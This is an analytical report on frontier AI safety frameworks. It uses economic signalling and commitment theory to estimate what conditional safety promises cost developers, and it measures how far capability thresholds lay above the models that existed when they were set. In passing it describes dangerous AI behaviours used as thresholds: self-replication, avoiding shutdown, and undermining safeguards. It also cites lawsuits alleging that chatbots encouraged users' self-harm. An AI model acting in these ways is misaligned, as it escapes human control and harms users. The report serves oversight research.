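# What distant safety commitments cost frontier AI developers

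## How frontier safety frameworks work

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind calls its version the Frontier Safety Framework. In these documents, most developers describe a dangerous ability, promise to test for it, and state what they will do if a model has it.

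Frontier safety frameworks address extreme harms. Anthropic (2023) described large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it. The dangers developers name most often are models that help someone make a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks, or do AI research at the level of a human expert.

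METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for such abilities, compared twelve developers' frameworks part by part in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table draws on that comparison. Model weights, in the second row, are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

| Part of a framework | What the developer sets out | Frameworks with this part (of 12) |
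|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Security for model weights | Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse of a model in use | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
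| Full elicitation | Efforts to draw out everything a model can do in a test | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the document | 12 |

All twelve developers included provisions for revising their frameworks, but only eight specified when they would stop developing a model. By METR's count, three of the twelve (Cohere, Naver and Nvidia) set no capability threshold. The kind of conditional promise this report examines is therefore common but not universal.

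### The if-then mechanism

The promise in a frontier safety framework is an if-then commitment, which takes effect only once a stated condition holds, usually that a model has reached a capability threshold. The developer tests the model, compares the result with the threshold, applies the matching safeguards, and delays training or release if the safeguards are not ready. Safeguards are any measures against a model's misuse, theft or misbehaviour, such as filters, access limits, monitoring and security controls.

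In its 2023 policy, for example, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it "would substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks.

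A model could also reach the level by showing early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. To meet this threshold, it had to pass half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One success in ten tries counted as passing a task. A sample task was to write a program that spreads across poorly protected computers. Anthropic had no such numerical threshold for weapons yet, and it acknowledged that experts disagreed about what to measure.

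Anthropic promised to run its tests every three months, and each time a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in technique. The company meant the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the level it was worried about. A model just below the warning level at one test can grow at most fourfold before the next, so it is still below the danger level by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, when the next test gives the warning. Anthropic (2026), in its running log of changes to the policy, acknowledges that in one domain it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin and had relied on rough predictions instead.

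ASL-3 required two sets of safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would harden its security until criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to be able to steal the weights, and states could do so only at significant expense. Before using the model inside or outside the company, Anthropic would have world-class experts attack it for dozens of hours per topic and confirm that they couldn't get seriously dangerous help from it. The company would also run automated detection of misuse and keep records of the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days.

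Anthropic promised to pause training if a model reached a test's warning level before the required security was ready, and to find out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company would write better tests, update the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the security measures existed. If a model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and its executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, a rare case of a framework dealing directly with money.

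OpenAI (2023) set out four ratings, "low", "medium", "high" and "critical", for a model's risk in each of four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. A model was rated "medium" for CBRN if it helped existing experts make a known threat. It was rated "high" if it gave such help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, or if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat.

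OpenAI rated each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. The rating without safeguards came from the worst case that testers could construct, including versions they had trained specially for misuse. The rating with safeguards decided what the company could do next:

- "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed."
- Only models with a score of "high" or below after safeguards could be developed further.

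If testers found that a new model could guide a first-year biology student through making a known pathogen, the model would rate "high" before safeguards. OpenAI would have to tighten security around it and could not release it until filters or other measures brought the rating down to "medium". Limiting access to trusted users might be enough. The company could keep developing the model in the meantime. It would have to stop only if the model rated "critical" and safeguards could not bring the rating down to "high", and even then it could continue work that made the model safer. OpenAI described a pause in deployment or development as a last resort.

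In their original rules, Anthropic promised to stop training if its security was not ready, whereas OpenAI promised to hold back the release at roughly the same level of danger. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. By August, OpenAI was rewriting its framework too, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

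### From two frameworks to twelve

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed such policies in 2023 and advised Anthropic on the first one. For some months only individual companies pursued the idea, and then governments took it up at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

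The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately reduced it, and to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. If no safeguard could do so, they would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". This commitment is as strong as any in the 2023 documents. But the commitments were voluntary, and each company would set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate".

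Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By the end of 2025, twelve of them had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung had published documents with a different purpose. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve developers in September 2026. So the number of frameworks has stopped growing, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them for legislation.

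### Present-harm obligations

Developers also face present-harm obligations, which are legal duties or liabilities for harm that people say AI products already cause. These obligations do not depend on any threshold. Three kinds matter for the comparison of costs: copyright infringement, defective products and discrimination. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement on 27 December 2023, nine days after OpenAI adopted its framework, alleging that they had trained their models on its articles without permission. Some families of people who died by suicide have sued chatbot makers under product liability law, which covers defective goods. OpenAI and Google both face wrongful-death claims that their chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged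 that a software company's screening tools had rejected him because of his race, age and disability.

Most frameworks leave out issues such as bias and privacy. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its policy complemented its work on bias, misinformation and privacy. Researchers often limit their scope in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it leaves out the bias, privacy and copyright questions that were in the previous edition. Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks are partial exceptions, since both include unlawful discrimination in their lists of risks.

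### The charge and the developers' answer

A company that promises to act if a future model proves dangerous pays for the safeguards only when that model arrives. Critics doubt that it will pay even then, because it runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the promise. Some frameworks also allow a company to relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, concluded in July 2026 that the frameworks had "weak teeth". It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of the twelve frameworks, found the wording so loose that outsiders struggle to determine whether a company has kept its commitments, which makes them easier to break without consequence.

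Anthropic's text gives this criticism some support. The company stated in 2023 that, apart from safety practices it already followed, its commitments did not alter current uses of Claude. It had already promised many of the measures it listed for existing models earlier that year, in voluntary commitments to the White House. The strictest version of the question is whether a framework has ever made a developer spend money or give up revenue when it otherwise would not have.

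Developers argue that safeguards should grow with danger. When Anthropic announced its policy, it said it wanted standards "appropriate to a model's potential for catastrophic risk", and compared them to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on sale. On this view, a threshold above current models' capabilities is deliberate. If a model gives a would-be poisoner no more help than a textbook, guarding its weights against foreign spies does little to prevent a poisoning, and the money would do more good elsewhere. Anthropic also argued that a company that must pause until its safeguards are ready has a commercial reason to get them ready. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two and would take substantial investment to meet.

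This answers the complaint about distance well, because a threshold above today's models can still place a heavy burden on a company if models reach it soon and the company then does what it promised. It answers the rest of the criticism much less well, because a company can match its safeguards to the danger without judging its own tests or keeping the power to change the rule when following it becomes burdensome.

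## Estimating what a commitment costs its maker

"Cheap" is a claim about an amount, and a reader can test it by estimating the amount. The expected cost of an if-then commitment is the cost of keeping it, multiplied by the chance that the company will have to pay and discounted for delay. Upkeep comes on top, as does any penalty for breaking the promise:

> Expected cost = upkeep cost + (chance that a model reaches the threshold in the period) × (chance that the company declares it) × (chance that the company neither waives nor rewrites the promise) × (cost of compliance) × (discount for delay) + expected penalty for breaking the promise

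Upkeep cost is what the company spends before any model reaches a threshold, mainly on staff, testing and reporting. The period is the time the estimate covers, such as the next three years. The chance that a model reaches the threshold depends partly on where the company sets it. For example, the promises seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

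Each later chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of declaring is the chance that the company announces a crossing when a model has crossed. It needs its own term because the company judges its own tests. Companies do not always wait for proof before making an announcement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 some developers announced only that they could not rule out a crossing.

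The cost of compliance includes only the spending and lost revenue that result from the promise. If a company would have guarded its model weights against thieves anyway, that spending does not count. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected technology partners because of the model's hacking ability, according to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication. Counting the lost sales as a cost of Anthropic's framework would require showing that the company would have released the model more widely without it.

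The discount applies because a bill due later is less of a burden today. At 12% a year, a two-year delay multiplies the cost by about 0.8. The expected penalty is the chance that the company breaks its promise, times the chance that someone makes it pay, times the discounted amount of the penalty. The penalty might be a fine, damages, or lost business from customers who leave.

### A worked example

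Suppose, using invented numbers, that compliance would cost $500 million and that the four factors are 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.16, so the expected cost before upkeep and penalties is $80 million. If the same duty were certain and due today, it would cost $500 million, more than six times as much.

| Factor | Invented value | Expected cost if this factor alone were 1 |
|---|---|---|
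| A model reaches the threshold | 0.5 | $160 million |
| The company declares it | 0.8 | $100 million |
| The company neither waives nor rewrites the promise | 0.5 | $160 million |
| Discount for delay | 0.8 | $100 million |

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the result. The smallest factors can rise by the largest proportion, so in this example the result depends most on the chance of reaching the threshold and the chance that the promise survives. Different inputs would change which factors matter most. If the threshold were so far above existing models that the chance of reaching it was only 0.05, the expected cost would be $8 million, and distance would matter more than any other factor.

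A penalty adds little to a commitment's expected cost unless it is both large and likely. In the example, a company whose model crosses the threshold has a 0.4 probability (0.8 × 0.5) of following through and a 0.6 probability of failing to. If one failure in ten brings a $100 million penalty, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 × $100 million × 0.8, or $2.4 million.

The factors also affect one another, because a heavier burden gives the company more reason to interpret a test result generously or revise the text. If the company doubles the safeguards it promises to $1 billion, and this cuts the promise's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.25, the expected cost is still $80 million. Stricter wording is therefore weak evidence that a commitment costs its maker more.

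### What a costly promise can prove

Economists care about the cost of a promise partly because it can help distinguish between the people who might make it. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence asked how employers could identify able workers when everyone claims to be able. In his example, employers pay a wage of 2 to workers with at least an amount *y* of schooling and 1 to the rest. That schooling costs a less able worker *y* but an able worker only *y*/2. If *y* is between 1 and 2, the extra wage is worth the schooling for able workers but not for less able ones, so schooling separates the two groups even if it teaches them nothing.

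The signal works because it costs bluffers more. A safety promise with loopholes can cost them less. In the invented example, a careful developer that always declares a crossing and never waives the promise has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.8 × $500 million, or $200 million. A careless developer that signs the same text, but declares a crossing with a probability of 0.4 and then keeps the promise with a probability of 0.1, expects to pay $8 million. Outsiders who see only the signature cannot tell the two apart, so the careless developer gets the same reputation at a much lower expected cost. It would expect to pay more than the careful one only if each broken promise cost it, on average, more than the $500 million it saved.

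CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied costly signalling to AI in an October 2023 brief. It defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender would suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it failed to make good on them. The brief used four types from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. A company incurs sunk costs, such as testing facilities, at the start, and instalment costs, such as continued verification, later. It also incurs reducible costs at the start but can recover some of them over time, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret. Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to abandon, and CSET included public promises to test AI models in this type. In the formula, spending on tests is part of upkeep, whereas tying hands contributes to the expected penalty.

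CSET also examined OpenAI's decision to publish a long account of GPT-4's risks when it launched the model. It judged this a weak signal of the company's commitment to safety, because the hugely popular release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed the account. CSET contrasted this with Anthropic's decision to delay the release of Claude. A delay costs money immediately, so a careless company would be reluctant to copy it. A promise to delay a later model is a much weaker signal until that model arrives.

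Much then depends on the penalty, and Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, finds almost none in the developers' voluntary commitments. No outside body can make a company justify changing its framework or penalize it for doing so, and rivals can undercut a company that spends more on safety. Rost's ratings are one analyst's judgement, and the paper also credits the companies with investing more in safety than any law required.

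### When the promise falls due

A company can mean what it promises and still have good reason to abandon it later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem, known as time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams there. That is the best policy at the time, but if people build anyway, the government's best choice becomes protecting their houses, and the builders know this in advance.

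In the invented example, when the developer publishes its framework, it weighs an expected cost of $80 million against the goodwill the promise earns. By the time it declares that a model has crossed the threshold, it has already received much of that goodwill, and keeping the promise costs the full $500 million. If it cares only about money, it will keep the promise only if breaking it would cost more than $500 million.

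*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two ways such promises weaken over time. The paper examines whether the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The first is the power shift problem: once a country has far more power, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial beside what it could gain by breaking its word. The second is the type shift problem: the people in charge, or their aims, may change. Both problems plausibly apply to companies. A model capable enough to cross a threshold may also be worth far more than its predecessors, and the executives who signed the framework may have left.

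Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by limiting their own choices. He imagined a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Once the seller sees the bet, he knows that the buyer has a strong reason not to go higher. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines commitment so that an actor makes one only if going back on it would be impossible or significantly costly. A promise that a company can rewrite at no cost doesn't meet this definition.

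A developer could copy the house buyer by placing $600 million with an independent trustee, who would give the money away if the company released a dangerous model without the promised safeguards. Keeping the promise, at $500 million, would then be cheaper than breaking it. If the deposit made the promise certain to survive, the expected cost in the example would rise from $80 million to $160 million, plus whatever the company could have earned on the deposit. Anthropic's 2023 promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause made a pause easier to bear without making it more expensive to skip one.

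### Whether a cheap promise is worthless

Economists call talk cheap when it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such talk can still be informative, because listeners act on what they hear and their actions affect the speaker. They imagine a firm choosing between a demanding job and an easy one for a new employee, Sally. If she would be bored in the easy job when she has high ability and miserable in the demanding one when she doesn't, she will tell the firm the truth about her ability. If the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, the firm learns nothing from her claim to be able.

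*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases between these extremes. A speaker whose interests partly match the listener's can credibly report a range, but not an exact figure. Suppose that a model's danger is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and that a government sets its response equal to the danger it expects. The company would always like a response 0.1 milder than the danger warrants. The government would not believe an exact figure, because the company would always understate it. But the company can truthfully report whether the danger is above or below 0.7. If it reports "below", the government responds at 0.35, the average of that range, and if it reports "above", the government responds at 0.85. A company whose model is at exactly 0.7 would like a response of 0.6, halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by lying. If its model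 is more dangerous than that, it prefers the strict response because the mild one would be much too weak.

The dividing line rises as the company's preferred understatement grows. When the understatement reaches 0.25, the line reaches 1 and the reports carry no information. A company's announcement that a model has crossed a capability threshold resembles such a coarse report. The announcement can be informative because developers do not want a catastrophe either, but a company with commercial reasons to play down danger will tend to make it late. Published test results may help. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied speakers who can also send a second kind of message that is harder to falsify. Test results that outsiders can try to reproduce come closer to that kind.

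An additional test for promises about future conduct is whether they are what Farrell and Rabin call self-committing, meaning that being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry them out. Telling a friend which restaurant you are going to is self-committing, because you want to eat where your friend will be. A promise to work hard on a joint project may not be. In their example, two partners get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack, but if only one slacks, that partner gets 8 and the other gets 5. Each partner does better by slacking, whatever the other believes.

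Like a promise to work hard, a promise to hold back a profitable model seems to do little to change a company's incentives unless other people rely on it. Customers may sign contracts that assume the safeguards, engineers may join because of them and threaten to leave if they disappear, and lawmakers may write the promise into a statute. A company that gave up little by making the promise would then risk losing business or staff, or violating the law, if it broke it.

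A commitment can also have a low expected cost just because its trigger is unlikely. A landlord's promise to rehouse tenants after a fire costs him little on average because fires are rare, but it still protects them if he would pay. The invented developer's equivalent is the 0.4 chance that, if it really crosses the threshold, it declares the crossing and keeps its promise. Moving the threshold further away lowers the expected cost without changing that chance, while weak tests and easy revisions lower both.

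### Responsible Care, a promise the chemical industry policed itself

Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the US chemical industry, is a closely studied case of companies judging their own compliance. The industry's main trade association created it in October 1989, after the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and public opinion turned against chemical companies in general. All the association's members had to join. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but let each company choose its own target. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

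King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical released by its toxicity. Members of the programme tended to be dirtier than comparable companies and did not improve faster. In some models they improved more slowly, though this result was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could have reported a large reduction that the programme did not cause.

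Companies chose whether to join, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using factors that influenced membership but should not have directly affected a plant's pollution. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found increases of 7–9% in air pollution relative to plant size, but only in some models. The evidence that membership did not reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of any increase.

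Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), however, estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. A different statistical method gave a smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented.

The most likely explanation is that companies bear much of the loss from their own accidents, whereas their neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. Accidents cost the US chemical industry $3–5 billion a year, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* An accident at one company also hurts other companies' reputations, and Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this effect shrank after the industry set up its programme. As the theory of cheap talk would predict, the same unenforced promise worked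 better where keeping it served the companies' own interests.

The association later tightened the rules. By 2002 it had replaced its old codes and added outside verification of security, a programme official told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 it required outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect of certification on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Inspectors make it more likely that someone notices a failure, but that adds little to the expected cost if the company then faces no consequences.

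King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the US nuclear industry's self-regulation, which had a government regulator behind it. The nuclear association twice gave that regulator its own assessments of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Responsible Care is a limited comparison for AI because its duties applied from the start, with no capability threshold to cross. Its record is evidence about how well companies police themselves, but it cannot show how much a distant threshold lowers the cost of a promise.

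## Measuring how far thresholds lay above existing models

The worked example used an invented 0.5 for the chance that a model reaches the threshold. We can now make a better estimate for some real promises, because developers have since treated new models as reaching thresholds above all the models they had in 2023.

A threshold's distance is the number of months from the day a developer published its wording to the day the developer first treated a later model as having reached it. To measure this, a reader needs the wording, both dates, and the developer's rating of its best model on the day of publication.

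| Threshold, in short | Published | Best model's rating at the time | First model treated as reaching it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3: substantially raises the risk of deliberate catastrophe | September 2023 | Claude 2, below | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 20 months |
| OpenAI, High in biology: helps people with basic training make a known threat | December 2023 | Not published | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 19 months |
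| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity: finds valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help | December 2023 | Not published | A model released in February 2026 | 26 months |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity: finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity without human help | December 2023 | Not published | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 32 months |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Levels | May 2024 | Below | Not established | – |
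| Meta, catastrophes that a model could uniquely enable | February 2025 | Not established | Not established | – |

### How firm the dates are

Anthropic's starting point is the clearest because, before publishing its policy, it had tested a model similar to Claude 2 for biological risks and for the ability to act alone, and found it to be below ASL-3 in both areas. The company did see early signs of danger in Claude 2, which sometimes gave information about causing mass harm that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to raise the risk much.

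The end date is less certain. Anthropic announced its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*), but it said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed them. By then its policy called for stronger safeguards whenever it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold. It had judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be below, and it released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 under the old safeguards. Twenty months is therefore the time it took until Anthropic could no longer be sure that all its models were below the threshold. If its earlier ratings were right, a model first crossed the threshold then or later.

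OpenAI's rows have no starting rating because the scorecard in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) was a template, with invented ratings of "low" and "medium" and placeholders such as "X%" for the results. It did not show how close GPT-4 was to "high". Sixteen months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) said in general terms that the company's tests had so far shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity.

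That 2025 document also changed some of the thresholds, so OpenAI's start and end dates refer to different texts. In 2023, one way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". In the 2025 version, doing so in many well-defended, critical systems was enough. Astra met the easier 2025 version, and the gap might have been longer under the original wording.

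The end date for Critical depends on what the reader wants to measure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical on 1 September. But OpenAI had already announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that level, and it was tightening its controls on the model's development. The August date is better for estimating cost because safeguards for a Critical model apply during development, though the two dates are less than a month apart.

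Google DeepMind described the risks in its first framework as beyond the reach of existing models. It is harder to date when this stopped being true, partly because the company applies safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, as a standard part of development (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, it added a lower tier of "tracked" levels in some domains.

Meta bases its thresholds on outcomes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the developers' industry body, describes this approach as testing whether a model could uniquely enable a particular route to catastrophe. The result can change when other tools improve, even if the model stays the same, so it is difficult to measure how far the threshold lies above the model. xAI has no row in the table because there is no dated rating to compare.

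### What the delay was worth

Delay alone saved the companies little. At the 12% annual discount rate used earlier, waiting 20 months reduces the present value of a cost by 17%, and waiting 32 months reduces it by 26%. Halving it would take about six years.

A distant threshold makes a promise much less burdensome only if the company thinks its models are unlikely to reach it during the period that matters. In hindsight, the chance of reaching the thresholds in the first four rows within three years was 1, or close to it if the precautionary ratings were too cautious. But the burden of a promise at signing depends on what the developer expects then, so developers' forecasts matter more than the dates.

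### What the developers expected

In 2023, Anthropic estimated that the ASL-3 requirements might matter within "the next year or two", and the gap was 20 months. It also saw a real risk that its next generation of models would qualify for ASL-3, but that generation, Claude 3, did not and stayed under the ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic had already begun work on some of the ASL-3 security measures when it published the policy. If a company in this position put the chance of reaching the threshold at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the expected cost in the worked example would rise from $80 million to $144 million.

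OpenAI's 2023 framework contained no forecast of this kind, and the company called its thresholds speculative. The framework described a scenario in which staff discover a better way to prompt a model and project that it will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The scenario illustrated how the company would make an urgent decision, so it is weak evidence of what anyone expected. It does suggest that OpenAI considered a sudden jump possible. In August 2026 the company wrote that it had published the framework "well before" models came near these levels.

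OpenAI's public statements became more specific as its models approached the thresholds. In April 2025 it wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. In June it announced that its models were approaching High in biology, and in July it treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution. In cybersecurity, 26 months passed before OpenAI treated a model as High, but only about seven more passed before one reached Critical, so a forecast based on the first interval would have put Critical much too late.

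Developers could not reliably calculate in advance how far thresholds lay above existing models. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the required sixfold margin in its tests with informal estimates because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large the margin should be.

A threshold based on computing power would be easier to locate, because a company knows how much it used for its last model and how much it plans to use for the next. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that computing power is a poor guide to danger. Small models can have harmful abilities, and some large models have none.

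### Thresholds without defined safeguards

A company can also name a threshold without deciding what it will do when a model reaches it. The cost of compliance is then undetermined when the company makes the promise. If the safeguards in the worked example could cost anywhere from $50 million to $2 billion, and the other factors stayed the same, the expected cost could be anywhere from $8 million to $320 million. The company would settle the amount later, when it knew what each option would cost.

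In 2023 Anthropic had not defined the abilities that would put a model at its fourth safety level, ASL-4, or the safeguards such a model would need. Its early guess was that an ASL-4 model might be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown indefinitely, or might have become the main source of national security risk in a field such as biological weapons. Stealing the model would have to be prohibitively expensive for a foreign state, even with help from many employees and the model itself. Anthropic would also need evidence that the model would not try to undermine its safeguards, and outside auditors to check the measures. The company thought security against such theft would probably require new research and several years of planning.

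Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it continued training any model past the ASL-3 warning level, which limited how long the gap could last. In March 2025, two months before it first used the ASL-3 safeguards, it dropped the promise, explaining that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in discrete levels. The same revision added some detail about higher thresholds. One covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. Another, called AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

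Less than a year later, in February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but acknowledged that the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

Two weeks after that judgement, Anthropic stopped listing specific controls for future levels, which it had found too rigid, and began describing the argument that a developer should be able to make about a model's safety. For models that could help expert teams create new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that such teams would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require security that can withstand well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's own, more modest plan is to apply protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. An outsider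 can estimate the cost of that plan from what Anthropic already does. The cost of making a strong argument is harder to estimate because it depends on who has to be convinced.

OpenAI also left its highest safeguards undefined, but it promised in its 2025 framework that if a model reached Critical in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, it would "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards. A halt could be very expensive, but OpenAI could end it by writing its own standard, so the cost would depend on how long that took and how strict the standard was. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical models and concluded that the document was not much of a commitment.

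The work was unfinished when Astra arrived. On 18 August 2026, sixteen months after promising to halt, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had spent recent weeks defining stronger security requirements and had started to put them in place. It also acknowledged that it needed an approach beyond its existing framework. It let some Astra training and testing continue under the new requirements and kept much of the rest paused. By 1 September, 25 days after its first warning about Astra, it had judged the safeguards good enough for release.

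A company that writes its requirements while a finished model is waiting for release knows how much delay each one will cause. OpenAI would have had less reason to set lenient requirements in April 2025, when nobody knew which product they would delay. The safeguards may well have been strong anyway, and OpenAI described the work as costly.

### Where a threshold should lie

Critics can point out that when Anthropic published the policy, it already had test results showing that its best model fell below its threshold. A company that wanted credit for a promise without having to act on it soon would have set thresholds above its existing models.

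A careful company might also have chosen distant thresholds, to avoid spending money on guarding models it did not consider dangerous. Safeguards burden users as well as the company. The filters Anthropic introduced for Claude Opus 4 use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. The Frontier Model Forum adds that safeguards against weapons and advanced cyberattacks can take a long time to prepare, so developers should set thresholds before they build the models. To leave time for that preparation, a threshold has to lie above existing models when the company publishes it.

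Both explanations predict the same position on publication day, so we cannot tell them apart from the gap in months. Internal forecasts would be the most direct evidence. In 2023, Anthropic promised to estimate before each training run how likely the model was to reach the next level, and to share the estimates with people such as its executives or board. OpenAI also promised to forecast risks. If a company's forecasts gave a high chance of an early crossing, it knowingly accepted a real cost. If they gave a very low chance, it had reason to think the promise would cost little, even if it had placed the threshold sensibly.

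Preparation is easier for outsiders to observe. A company that expects never to reach a threshold has little reason to spend money preparing for it. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it used them, and OpenAI described its preparations for the High threshold in biology a month before it needed them. This suggests that both companies took those thresholds seriously. OpenAI's late work on safeguards for Critical models is less reassuring.

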